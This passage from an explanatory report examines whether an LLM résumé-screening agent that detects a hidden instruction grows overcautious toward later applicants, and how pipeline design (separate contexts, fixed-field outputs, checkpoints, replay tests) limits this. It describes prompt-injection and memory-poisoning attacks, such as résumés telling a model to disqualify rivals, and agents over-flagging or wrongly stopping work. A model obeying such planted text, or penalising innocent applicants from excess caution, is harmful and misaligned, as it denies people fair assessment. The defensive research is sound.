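Temkit's abstract says the overall shift is towards "no", but the paper's formula and examples imply the opposite. For histories that were mostly "no", the score is the rate of "no" after the history minus the rate for the item alone. That score is negative, so "no" became less common. In a separate test with two models, the probability that the reply would begin with "yes" also rose, whether the history was mostly "yes" or mostly "no". In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a rude comment about a "dumbest idea" all ten times when it judged the comment alone, but accepted it all ten times after ten mostly negative verdicts.

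On this reading, the models rejected fewer items after any history of earlier verdicts. The drop was largest when those verdicts were mostly rejections, which is a contrast effect. But an evenly split history had almost as large an effect, so most of the drop came from having earlier verdicts at all.

In a control with two small models, Temkit replaced 50 evenly split code verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers on topics such as the capital of France. The drop in rejections shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a long context alone was not enough to produce the full shift.

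For the screening agent, subtracting the control rate would remove this general shift and leave the difference between histories with more and fewer rejections. In Temkit's data, moving from an even split to 90% "no" lowered rejections by a further 1.2 points overall and 4.6 points on ambiguous items. One flagged application changes the mix of verdicts much less than that, although a striking attack might have a larger effect than an ordinary rejection.

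The shift was about the same after 5 earlier items as after 50. Temkit also placed five mostly negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a history of 50 otherwise balanced ones. Rejections fell by 36 to 39 points in all three cases, and Temkit concludes that position doesn't matter. But 50 balanced verdicts alone lowered rejections by an average of about 37 points for the same two models and code questions. The five mostly negative verdicts may have added nothing, in which case the test can't show whether their influence fades.

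In another experiment, three models judged all the items in one conversation, with their own earlier verdicts left in the history. The rate of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%. However, the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, so the rise would have been much the same if the models had judged each item alone.

The contrast effect in these studies seems to conflict with 3R-Bench, where forged refusals made models more cautious, a result closer to assimilation. One possible explanation is that the user in 3R-Bench repeated the refused question, so a consistent assistant had a reason to refuse again. Temkit's models judged new items, and rejecting a comment full of threats gives a model no reason to reject one that is merely rude.

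The screening agent's task has features of both. The agent judges new documents against a standard, so an obvious attack could make minor oddities seem less serious. It also writes the same kind of assessment each time, so it could copy its earlier warning. The first effect would reduce false positives and the second would increase them, and the existing studies don't show which would be stronger.

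### The missing experiment

A direct test would put a hidden instruction in one item, confirm that the model detected it, and compare the false positives on later, unrelated items with those in a control run. No published study appears to have done this.

BatchSafeBench comes close in one respect, because Yue and Yao asked the same questions with and without an attack. With the warning in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted more than 99% of the attacks, so its accuracy in those batches shows whether resisting an attack affected the other answers.

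| Type of question | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with a resisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 96.2% | 95.0% to 96.2% |
| Reading | 92.8% | 92.1% to 92.2% |

Accuracy fell by about a percentage point at most. The comparison is slightly uneven because the batches without an attack also lacked the warning. More importantly, a suspicious model has few ways to act on its suspicion when answering a maths problem. Each problem has one correct answer, and the model had no option to mark a question as manipulated. An agent that looks for manipulation in applications can mark any of them as manipulated.

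A researcher could make each pair of exposed and control sessions by copying one session after application 8. In a third copy, the ninth application could contain something odd but harmless, such as text garbled by a file converter, to check whether any effect comes from the attack or from anything unusual.

The copying matters because the agent won't detect every attack. Suppose it detects more of them in sessions where its earlier assessments were strict. If the researcher kept every control session but only the attacked sessions where the agent detected the attack, the exposed group would be stricter from the start, and the attack would seem to cause more false positives than it did. When the agent misses an attack, the researcher should therefore drop all the copies of that session.

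Running the same applications as a batch could help separate the effect of reading the attack from the effect of the model's own warning about it, which a session can't do. In a batch, the model reads the hidden instruction in application 9 before it assesses any application, but it assesses applications 1 to 8 before it writes anything about application 9. If false positives rose among those eight, the model could not be copying its own written warning, unless it was a reasoning model that had mentioned the attack in its intermediate steps. If they rose only among applications 10 to 50, the warning would be the more likely cause.

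## Designing pipelines that process many items

An employer who designs a screening pipeline has to choose what each assessment may depend on, even without knowing the size of the carryover effect. Sometimes that should include an earlier attack, because the attack is evidence about the next item.

### When later caution is right

An attack in application 9 is evidence about application 10 only if the two are connected. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio: the probability of an attack in application 9 if application 10 is hostile, divided by the probability of one if application 10 is clean. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the odds that application 10 was hostile to begin with:

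odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1% of applications are hostile, so the odds start at 1 to 99. With a likelihood ratio of 50, the odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. If the applicants act independently, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%, however blatant the attack was.

A ratio of 50 is plausible when applications come through recruitment agencies. It would arise if 3% of agencies hid instructions in a third of their résumés and the rest never did. Finding one hidden instruction would then show that the agency was one of the 3%, so about a third of its other résumés would contain one too.

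Most of that agency's applicants would still be innocent, so the attack justifies checking their résumés more closely but not rejecting them. Suppose strange formatting appears in 60% of hostile résumés and 10% of clean ones. Finding it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 6% for an unconnected applicant's résumé, and from 34% to about 75% for one from the suspect agency. The agent should therefore treat the same formatting differently depending on who sent the file, but processing the files in a shared session doesn't ensure that it will.

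In a conversation with a single user, every message has the same source, so deliberate carryover makes more sense. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to resist users who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Before each reply, the prompt tells the model to check the whole conversation for signs of manipulation, rate how plausible innocent and hostile readings are, and assign a risk score from 1 to 5. The score determines whether the model answers fully, answers within limits or declines. The prompt also tells the model to treat repeated rewording of a refused request as strong evidence of bad intent, even when the latest version is milder.

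Across seven kinds of attack, the average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.9% to 14.5% after this training. During attacks, the model answered fully on 97% of first turns and declined on 76% of seventh turns. Some of the rise in refusals must come from the attacks themselves, which escalate with each turn. In harmless conversations, the model almost never found signs of manipulation.

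The trained model also fully answered about 93% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, the same share as before training. But Miah and colleagues used single prompts for that test, so it doesn't show how the model responds to a harmless request after an attack. Their method would also suit the résumé queue poorly, because it would treat résumés from 50 strangers as one person's behaviour developing over time.

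### How many items come after an attack

The number of applicants at risk depends on how many of them share a session. Suppose a share *h* of items is hostile and the items arrive in random order. The item in position *i* has *i* − 1 items before it, and the chance that all of those are benign is (1 − *h*)<sup>*i*−1</sup>. Averaging over a session of *n* items gives the share of benign items that come after at least one hostile one:

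*E* = 1 − [1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>] / (*nh*)

The table uses a hostile rate of 2% and assumes that an attack lowers by 17.5 percentage points the share of borderline applications that get a full, normal assessment. The last two columns give the average loss over all borderline applications, first if the effect lasts until the session ends and then if it reaches only the next item.

| Items per session | Benign items after an attack | Loss if the effect lasts | Loss if only the next item is affected |
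|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.4% | 6.4 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 8.5% | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 1 | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

The 17.5-point drop is only illustrative. Yang and colleagues measured it on ambiguous security questions after two forged refusals of the same question, whereas each application comes from a different person. The effect on résumés could be far smaller, or could even go in the opposite direction.

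As the last column shows, cutting sessions from 50 items to ten removes about three-quarters of the loss if the effect lasts, but almost none of it if the effect fades after one item. Short sessions are therefore a less certain remedy than separate sessions.

The share of hostile items matters as much as the session length. In the hireEZ data, about one résumé in 1,400 contained an explicit hidden instruction. At that rate, 1.7% of benign applications in a 50-item session would come after such a résumé, and the average loss on borderline applications would be 0.3 points even if the effect never faded. The share could be much higher in an inbox that attackers target.

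The average also doesn't show how much the risk depends on an applicant's position in the session. At a 2% hostile rate, the first applicant in a 50-item session never comes after an attack, while the last has a 63% chance of coming after at least one. If the agent processes applications in order of arrival, people who applied late bear most of the risk. Shuffling the order spreads the risk more fairly but doesn't reduce the total.

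### One context for each application

The employer can eliminate exposure within the session by giving each application its own context window, containing only the standing instructions and that application. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) calls a version of this design map-reduce. A separate model call processes each document in the "map" step, and ordinary software or another model combines the results in the "reduce" step.

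One of their ten case studies is a résumé screener. In the simplest design, a single model reads all the résumés together, so a hidden instruction can promote its author or tell the model to disregard everyone who worked for a certain company. In the map-reduce design, a separate call turns each résumé into a few fixed fields, such as years of experience, or into a score. The reduce step then picks the highest-ranked candidates. A dishonest applicant can still inflate their own result but can't interfere with how the model reads anyone else's résumé.

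Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed this pattern to contain attacks and didn't measure whether it also prevents excess caution. It should, because if application 10's context contains nothing from application 9, the model has no earlier attack to react to and no earlier warning to copy.

Separate contexts cost more than one large batch but far less than a running session. In the earlier cost example, 50 separate calls process 150,000 tokens. A single session of 50 calls processes 1,375,000, not counting the agent's own replies, because it resends the growing history at every step. Five sessions of ten calls would process 375,000. Many providers discount repeated text, but even with a 90% discount in both designs, the single session would cost about three times as much as the separate calls.

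An agent that sees one application at a time can't notice that two applicants sent the same résumé under different names, or that twelve files contain the same hidden sentence. Ordinary software can search for such matches before the agent reads anything. The agent may also apply slightly different standards in separate calls. The employer can reduce that risk by putting the same few graded examples in every prompt, so that any influence the examples have is the same for every applicant.

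The separation also has to be real, because stored notes and restrictions on the provider account can still connect one application to the next.

Other kinds of work depend more on what came before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4% of turns in real conversations were largely self-contained, while the rest relied on earlier turns to some degree. It also found that models often answered about as well with much less history. An agent answering the fifth e-mail in a thread needs the first four, so it makes sense to give each thread its own context.

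Removing too much of the conversation history can make a task fail. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a method that deletes all of the assistant's earlier messages. This helped when the user's messages contained everything the model needed. But in a customer-service test with software tools, every model's success rate fell to 0%, because the results of earlier tool calls existed only in the deleted messages. The screening agent must therefore store anything an application legitimately needs, such as a reply from a reference-checking service, with that application rather than in the session history.

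### Passing on verdicts instead of text

To make a shortlist, the employer has to combine results from the separate contexts. The safest way is for each call to return a few fields with a limited set of values, such as a score from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no answer to whether the file contained hidden instructions. Ordinary software then sorts the scores. No model reads the other applicants' results, so one applicant's flag can't affect another's score.

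If the agent returned only one score, it could take off two points because it suspected manipulation, and nobody would know why. With separate fields for merit and manipulation, the employer can decide what a flag should mean and change that policy later without reassessing anyone.

Free text is the weak point in the agent's output format. If the format includes a field for the agent's reasons, the agent may quote the hidden instruction there, and any model that reads the field will receive both the attack and the warning. The pipeline can store the reasons for human reviewers without passing them to the next step.

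Fixed fields also discard information. Someone has to decide in advance which qualities matter, and an applicant with an unusual career may fit none of the categories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a way to turn this limited data into a readable comparison. One model, which never sees a résumé, writes a sentence with gaps, such as "This candidate has ___ more years of experience than the others." Separate calls extract the numbers from each résumé, and a program fills the gaps. This keeps instructions in the résumés out of the comparison, but a résumé can still cause the extracting model to return a false number.

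If a model does the final ranking, even the verdicts alone could change the standard it applies, since earlier verdicts have shifted later ones in some tests. Software that sorts numbers doesn't have this weakness.

### Restarting after a flagged item

Employers that keep a shared session anyway can save a copy of the context window, called a checkpoint, after each application. When the agent flags application 9, the software discards everything added since the checkpoint after application 8 and continues with application 10. A person or a separate model call then assesses application 9, so that the applicant is still considered.

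Deleting only the hostile document isn't enough if the agent has already gone on to other work. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris, then deletes that message and the chatbot's acknowledgement, but later replies still reveal the city. In another example, the model could see only the five latest messages. Its fourth reply revealed the location even though the original statement was no longer visible, because an earlier reply had passed the information on.

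Ohrimenko therefore defines everything that a message *m* may have influenced as

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ written with *m* in its context

The set contains the message, every reply the model wrote with the message in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on. To delete the message properly, the software has to remove the whole set.

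In a single session that keeps its full history, this set grows with every step. If the agent catches the attack immediately, the set contains only application 9 and the agent's reply to it. If a reviewer discovers the hidden instruction after application 30, the set also contains the assessments of applications 10 to 30, and the agent has to redo all 21. Most of them might come out the same, since the set includes everything the attack could have influenced, not just what it did. But the employer can't tell which ones would change without redoing them.

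Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits the damage by giving the model only the earlier messages that are relevant to each query and recording which ones it used. Fewer replies then depend on any one message. For independent résumés, the same principle supports using a separate context for each application, because no earlier application is relevant to the next.

Some evidence suggests that rebuilding a context removes an unwanted influence. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, models had misread a coding task early on and kept building on the mistake. When software discarded the model's replies and restarted it from a fresh statement of the user's request, the share of correct final answers rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. The researchers had selected difficult cases, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The unwanted influence was also an error rather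 than an attack.

A restart removes only attacks that somebody detects, and it can't undo actions outside the conversation, such as an e-mail the agent has already sent. It also discards useful results along with the hostile text. For this reason, the same researchers capped their default method at three restarts per conversation. If an attacker could trigger unlimited restarts, a few hostile résumés might stop the queue from ever finishing.

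### Keeping the warning outside the context

After a restart, the agent has no trace of the attack, which is appropriate for unconnected applicants but not for others from the same agency. The employer can solve this by recording the attack in a separate log that the agent doesn't read. Each entry would list the application's number, its source, the date, the kind of manipulation, and who or what detected it.

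Ordinary software can then apply the likelihood calculation, which a model in a shared session may or may not do. If application 27 comes from the same agency as application 9, the software sends it for closer inspection, for example by a person or a detector with a lower threshold. Otherwise, the agent assesses it as it would have before the attack.

This follows the advice of Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, to include a detail in a prompt only if it changes the answer, constrains the work or helps to verify the result. Their tutorial offers advice, not measurements. An attack by a stranger shouldn't change the next applicant's assessment, so under this rule the next prompt shouldn't mention it.

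The log is reliable only if it correctly records who sent what. An applicant can invent an agency, and a dishonest agency could submit a doctored résumé in a rival's name to get all of the rival's candidates extra scrutiny. The employer should therefore check the source against its own records, as with any warning that might stop an agent's work. A log entry should also lead only to a closer look, which does little harm to an innocent applicant. Automatic rejection would punish them for something another person did.

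### Why "ignore that" is weaker than deletion

It would be simpler to leave application 9 in the session and tell the agent to disregard it. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, give a mathematical reason for doubting this. A model calculates a score *s*<sub>j</sub> for each token it can attend to and converts the scores into attention weights:

*a*<sub>j</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>)

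Standard attention gives every available token some weight because the exponential function is never zero. An instruction to ignore a passage adds tokens to the calculation and may shrink the passage's weight, but only removing the passage makes its weight exactly zero.

The argument doesn't show that the weight is large enough to matter, because a weight of one in a billion is also greater than zero and would have no noticeable effect on the answer. The paper's other evidence comes from one of the authors, who built an elaborate chatbot system for personal use and found that instructions failed to keep its parts separate. One person's experience can't show how often this happens.

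Tests of memory give better evidence. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Sun (2025), who gave models a stream of values in which later entries replaced earlier ones, then asked for the latest value. Telling the models to ignore the old values helped only slightly. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that most wrong answers in such tests were old values, even when the correct value was near the end of the prompt with a clear cue. Larger models resisted interference from old values better, but a longer context window made no significant difference.

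In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier information interfered with later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested, and more than 97% of the wrong answers showed no uncertainty. An employer therefore can't rely on the screening agent to report that application 9 is still affecting it. But these experiments tested recall, and a model that confuses two values won't necessarily stay suspicious after an attack.

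*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* is more relevant here because it concerns judgement. Its method uses a second model to infer what the user wants. When this model also received the assistant's earlier replies, final accuracy on two of three kinds of task was lower than with no intervention. Instructing it to rely only on the user's statements didn't close the gap, so the researchers removed the assistant's replies from its input.

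Instructions can help, as the warning that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the batch experiments showed. An employer can reasonably tell the agent to judge each application on its own merits, since that sentence takes almost no effort to add. But its effect varies between models, so the employer would have to measure it for the model in use. Deletion, by contrast, removes the hostile text whichever model the employer uses.

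### Summaries and long-term memory

A summary can preserve a warning and make it broader. Suppose the software condenses applications 1 to 30, and the model writes that one applicant attempted manipulation and that reviewers should remain alert. The hostile document is no longer in the context, but the model will read the next 20 applications after a general warning in its own voice that doesn't identify the applicant it concerned.

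The evidence on summaries is mixed. For the agents Wan and colleagues tested, summaries worked about as well as deletion. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a model that faithfully summarised the whole conversation didn't match the gain from rebuilding the conversation around the user's request, even with more computing power. One difference is that a faithful summary includes whatever went wrong in the conversation.

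The same researchers compared a fixed template with a free rewrite by a model. Unlike the template, the rewrite could carry planted errors into the new context. But the template also lost most of the correct facts that the researchers had planted. A template is the better choice for the screening queue because the session needs to retain very little. Software can fill in how many applications the agent has finished and which comes next, without asking a model to describe the session so far.

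Long-term memory extends the problem beyond the session. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, security specialists warn that an attacker can plant a false fact or instruction in an assistant's stored notes through an ordinary web page or e-mail. The assistant may then act on it weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. So far, researchers have demonstrated this more often than attackers have used it.

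The agent can cause a similar problem without an attacker. After application 9, it might store a note that résumés with unusual formatting tend to contain hidden instructions. That would be a sweeping conclusion from one case, and in every later batch it would count against designers and people who use file converters. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told IT Pro that each memory should be stored with its source and date, and that unverified ones should be subject to review and expiry. With those details, a reviewer could see that the note is based on a single résumé and delete it.

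Asking an assistant to forget something may not work. Ohrimenko removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the fact, but later referred to it because the chat history still contained it. ChatGPT also brought up a fact after being asked to forget it. These individual demonstrations don't establish how often forgetting fails, but they show that an operator has to check every place where a product stores text. For a screening agent, the simplest option is to turn off long-term memory.

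### A replay test

A team that can't isolate its items, or wants to check whether its isolation works, can measure carryover. The basic test runs the same queue twice, once with the hostile item (the exposed session) and once with an ordinary item in its place (the control session).

The later items largely determine whether the test can detect a change in the agent's behavior. An ordinary résumé may get the same assessment in both runs even if the agent has become warier. The team should therefore include borderline cases, such as garbled text, boastful summaries or quotations from security manuals. To find them, the team can give the agent each item alone several times and keep those it flags only some of the time. The test should also include ordinary items, which make up most real queues, and a few that contain genuine attacks.

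Next, the team places the hostile item second, tenth or thirtieth to see whether its influence depends on how much work the agent has already done. The team also varies how similar the item is to later ones to see how far the effect spreads. One version could share its layout and job title with the borderline résumés, while another could be an attack in a completely different kind of document. The team should also change the order of the later items between pairs of sessions.

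The team also has to confirm that the attack reached the agent. Xiao did this by adding a unique marker to each false warning, replaying the agent's reading steps and checking that the marker appeared in the results. Without this check, if a filter silently removed the hostile text, the team could wrongly conclude that the agent had no carryover.

Exposed and control sessions should alternate over the same period, because providers change their models and safety software without much notice. The two groups should also use separate accounts if the provider's terms allow it. On a shared account, a restriction triggered by the hostile items could also affect the control sessions, and the comparison would understate the effect.

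For each later item, the log should record which model answered and distinguish a normal assessment, a hedged or incomplete one, a false flag, a refusal written by the model, a provider block and a missing result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested security agents, shows why these definitions matter. It detected refusals from typical phrases in the agent's text and from a content-filter code sent by the provider. One of its two benchmarks counted a refusal only if the run had failed, while the other counted a refusal anywhere in the run. Each benchmark reported a single refusal rate that combined both sources. A replay test needs to report them separately, because a provider block and a cautious model require different remedies.

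That study also stopped a run at the first refusal the software detected, which would hide any carryover. A replay test has to continue the queue after a refusal so the team can see how the model handles the next item.

The number of sessions a team needs depends on how often the agent flags borderline items without an attack. The table shows how many sessions of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in that rate at the 5% significance level, counting one later item per session.

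| False flags in control sessions | False flags in exposed sessions | Sessions of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

Matching the sessions in pairs can reduce these numbers. In a paired comparison, only the pairs with different outcomes carry information, and the team tests whether more of them changed in one direction than in the other. For a five-point effect, the number of pairs required is roughly

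*N* = 7.85 × *d* / 0.05²

where *d* is the share of pairs whose outcomes differ. If 10% differ, about 310 pairs are enough.

The share of pairs whose answers differ can be much higher. When Yang and colleagues compared direct questions with the same questions after a scripted dialogue, 147 of 600 pairs changed from full compliance to something less and 45 changed the other way. With 32% of pairs changing, detecting a five-point effect would take about 1,000 pairs. Pairing therefore does little to reduce the number of items needed if the agent often gives different answers to the same item.

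Detecting large effects takes far fewer pairs. With 51 pairs, Xiao could be confident that a caution-first instruction changed Gemini's behaviour, because 41 pairs changed from finishing the task to failing it and none changed the other way. But 51 pairs are too few for precise estimates. Under the original instructions, the estimated rate of wrongful stops was 9.8%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 21%.

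A team can get more information from each session by including several borderline items, although answers from the same session aren't independent. If each session has ten such items and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the ten answers provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The team would then need about 300 sessions instead of the 1,090 in the middle row to estimate the average effect over all ten positions. Detecting a five-point effect separately for each of three positions and two levels of similarity would take about six times as many sessions.

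The same test can check whether a pipeline keeps applications isolated from each other. If each application has its own context, the hostile item should make no difference to later ones beyond chance. A clear difference would mean that something still connects them, such as a stored note, a shared summary or a restriction on the account.
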